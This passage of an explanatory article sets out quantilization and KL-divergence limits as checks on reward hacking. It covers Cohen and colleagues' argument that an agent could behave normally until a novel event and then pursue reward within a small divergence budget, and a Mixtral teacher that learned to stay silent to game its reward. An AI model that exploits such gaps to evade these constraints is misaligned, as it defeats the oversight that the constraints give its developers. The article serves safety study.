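The random choice is essential. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a robot that maximises usefulness minus a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on one action. If people take that action once in a million decisions, the robot takes it a million times as often, and any hidden harm grows in proportion.

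### Hidden benefits and a test on three games

The bound covers harms that the utility function omits, but the function may also omit benefits. For example, drivers who stay behind the cyclist may shield him from faster traffic, but a quantilizer that counts only time never copies them. Carey shows that if the omitted harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation guarantees any level of performance.

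Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a program that maximised this reward fell over. In another, a pinball program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximising programs on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, with a q of 0.01, and did somewhat worse at the other two.

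Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but that claim is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline. Pinball was also the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human attempts, so they only approximated the mathematical version.

### Limiting the average departure from human behaviour

Developers of language models more often limit the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If π(a) is the probability that the robot takes action a, its divergence from the human distribution is

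KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/D(a)]

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the robot behaves exactly like the human model, and infinite if the robot ever does something to which the model assigns zero probability.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the human model is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats when q is 0.01. But limiting a robot's KL divergence to 4.6 nats is a much weaker restriction than setting q to 0.01, because it limits the average departure from the human model rather than the departure for each action. If the human model does serious harm once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer does so in at most 1% of decisions, while a robot with only the KL limit could do so in about 57%.

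In practice, developers often subtract a multiple λ of the divergence from the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the policy that maximises the result:

π(a) ∝ D(a) exp(R(a)/λ)

Here R(a) is the reward for action a. If two actions are equally common among humans but the reward for one is 10λ higher, the robot takes the higher-reward action about 22,000 times as often. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula by treating the original model as a prior belief and updating it on the assumption that the output is good.

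Best-of-n sampling is closer to a quantilizer. A language model writes n responses, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that a larger n increases the reward but also the divergence from the model's original distribution. Each draw produces response a with probability D(a), so the program keeps that response with probability at most n × D(a). For n = 100, this cap is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

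### When the human model is only a prediction

All these limits are relative to a model of human behaviour, which a developer usually has to learn from recordings. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when the model is learned this way, a KL limit can fail even if every recorded human was trustworthy.

Suppose a careful driver never swerves at pedestrians, but the data on her driving can't rule it out, so a predictor trained on that data gives swerving a probability of one in a million. A robot that swerves at pedestrians once in a million decisions would match the predictor perfectly, but its divergence from the real driver would be infinite because she never does it.

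The main theorem, which concerns new situations, assumes an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the human's record and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that describes the human well can be altered by adding an instruction to pursue the highest possible reward once some event E has happened. If E has never happened, the altered program fits the record just as well as the original, and the predictor gives it less weight only because it is longer.

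If the added instruction took 20 bits, the modified version would have about a millionth of the original's weight. A robot could behave normally until E and then switch to pursuing reward, with a total divergence from the predictor of at most about 14 nats. Most of this divergence arises around the switch, because the predictor then assigns increasing probability to the robot continuing to pursue reward. The theorem matters if the reward is flawed enough that earning nearly the maximum would be harmful, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for advanced systems.

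More recordings hardly help, because they make some events familiar but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still constantly meet unprecedented road conditions.

Limiting KL divergence is better than limiting total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Even with a perfect human model, a robot with a 1% limit on total variation distance could have a 1% chance of doing something no human would ever do.

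### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. They trained a version of it to play a teacher talking to a student, with the original Mixtral playing the student. The teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

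With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time, and the short turns left room for more turns. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, and later ones used little. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only part of the time. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total budget did not weaken the effect.

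Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and rated the original teacher above the 20-nat version 89% of the time and above the 10-nat version 85% of the time. This is good evidence that a trained program can switch to simple behaviour that people rarely show, with only a small divergence from its original behaviour. It is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour, because a silent teacher is merely unhelpful and, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, present systems are not capable enough to show the full failure.

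### Asking for help when the models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the human that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model predicts a 90% chance that a driver will brake and a 10% chance that they will steer, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator would brake 60% of the time, steer 10% of the time, and ask a human for help the remaining 30% of the time.

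If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the real human would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the human. The imitator also requests help less often as it learns. However, Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

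In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until somebody wants the AI to do something people can't. Limiting a robot car strictly to human actions would forbid it from braking a tenth of a second after a hazard appears, since no driver reacts that fast. A designer could limit the kinds of manoeuvre the car makes but not their timing. Another reader suggested checking that behaviour looks normal when summarised as well as step by step, which might catch the silent teacher.

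Newer tests suggest a difficulty besides the quality of the human model. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) penalised programs for departing from a policy already known to be safe. Often, any penalty strong enough to stop them from exploiting a flawed reward also blocked real improvements. This happened when the best behaviour differed greatly from the safe policy.

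Other researchers apply pessimism to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but that the language model did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to avoid overestimates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to best-of-n sampling and proves that this helps in a simplified setting. Some developers have dropped the penalty anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, so Cohen and colleagues' statement that all leading language models use the penalty may be out of date.

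### Reckless people in the data

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends pure imitation against arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction. Even if the paper is right, a robot that perfectly imitated drivers would still crash as often as drivers do.

A quantilizer can be much worse, because reckless actions often save time. In the cyclist example, 1% of drivers overtake on a blind bend. With q set to 0.01, the robot does so every time. The guarantee permits this, because it allows the robot to do up to 100 times as much harm as people.

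A designer could train the human model only on careful drivers. But if this removed nine out of ten blind-bend overtakings, the rest would still make up about 0.1% of the data, and the robot would overtake on the bend about 10% of the time. Penalising the danger in the utility function is more effective. If blind-bend overtaking ranks last, any q up to 0.99 excludes it. This works only for dangers the designer has thought of, so it makes sense to penalise those and also keep q fairly high to limit the unknown ones.

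### Thousands of robots making the same choice

Some actions are harmless until many people take them. Suppose 2% of drivers avoid a traffic jam by cutting through a street beside a school. Among 1,000 drivers, that is about 20 cars, too few to cause harm. If 1,000 robots each use a q of 0.02 and the shortcut is the fastest route, all of them take it. Each robot does something a human might do, but the children now have to cross a busy road.

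The bound fails here because it holds only if the harm of one robot's action doesn't depend on what the other robots do. The operator could instead apply the quantilizer to the fleet's combined plan. If drivers choose independently, days when more than about 30 in 1,000 take the shortcut would be rare, so a fleet with a q of 0.02 would send roughly that many down it.

A single robot has the same problem over time, and MIRI lists repeated games among the quantilizer's weaknesses. Suppose speeding, following closely and braking late each save time, and people do each one independently on 10% of trips. They then do all three on one trip in 1,000. A robot that makes each choice separately with a q of 0.1 does all three on every trip. If it chose a plan for the whole trip with the same q, it would do all three on at most one trip in 100. But it would need to learn the distribution of human behaviour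 over whole trips, which is much harder than learning it for single decisions.

### Situations no recorded human has faced

Suppose a robot car is driving on a motorway when half of its cameras fail. No human driver has been in that position, so the human model's probabilities are guesses. They might be 60% for slowing down, 35% for pulling over and 5% for carrying on at full speed. If the utility function counts only time, a quantilizer with a q of 0.05 always carries on at full speed. Because the 5% comes from a lack of data rather than from how people behave, the quantilizer's bound on harm is no use for comparing the robot's harm with a real person's.

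The pessimistic imitator would probably ask for help here. But a remote operator might take ten seconds to answer, and at 108 km/h the car covers 300 metres in that time. The car needs a backup action, such as slowing down gradually, and whether that is safe depends on what the drivers behind it do.
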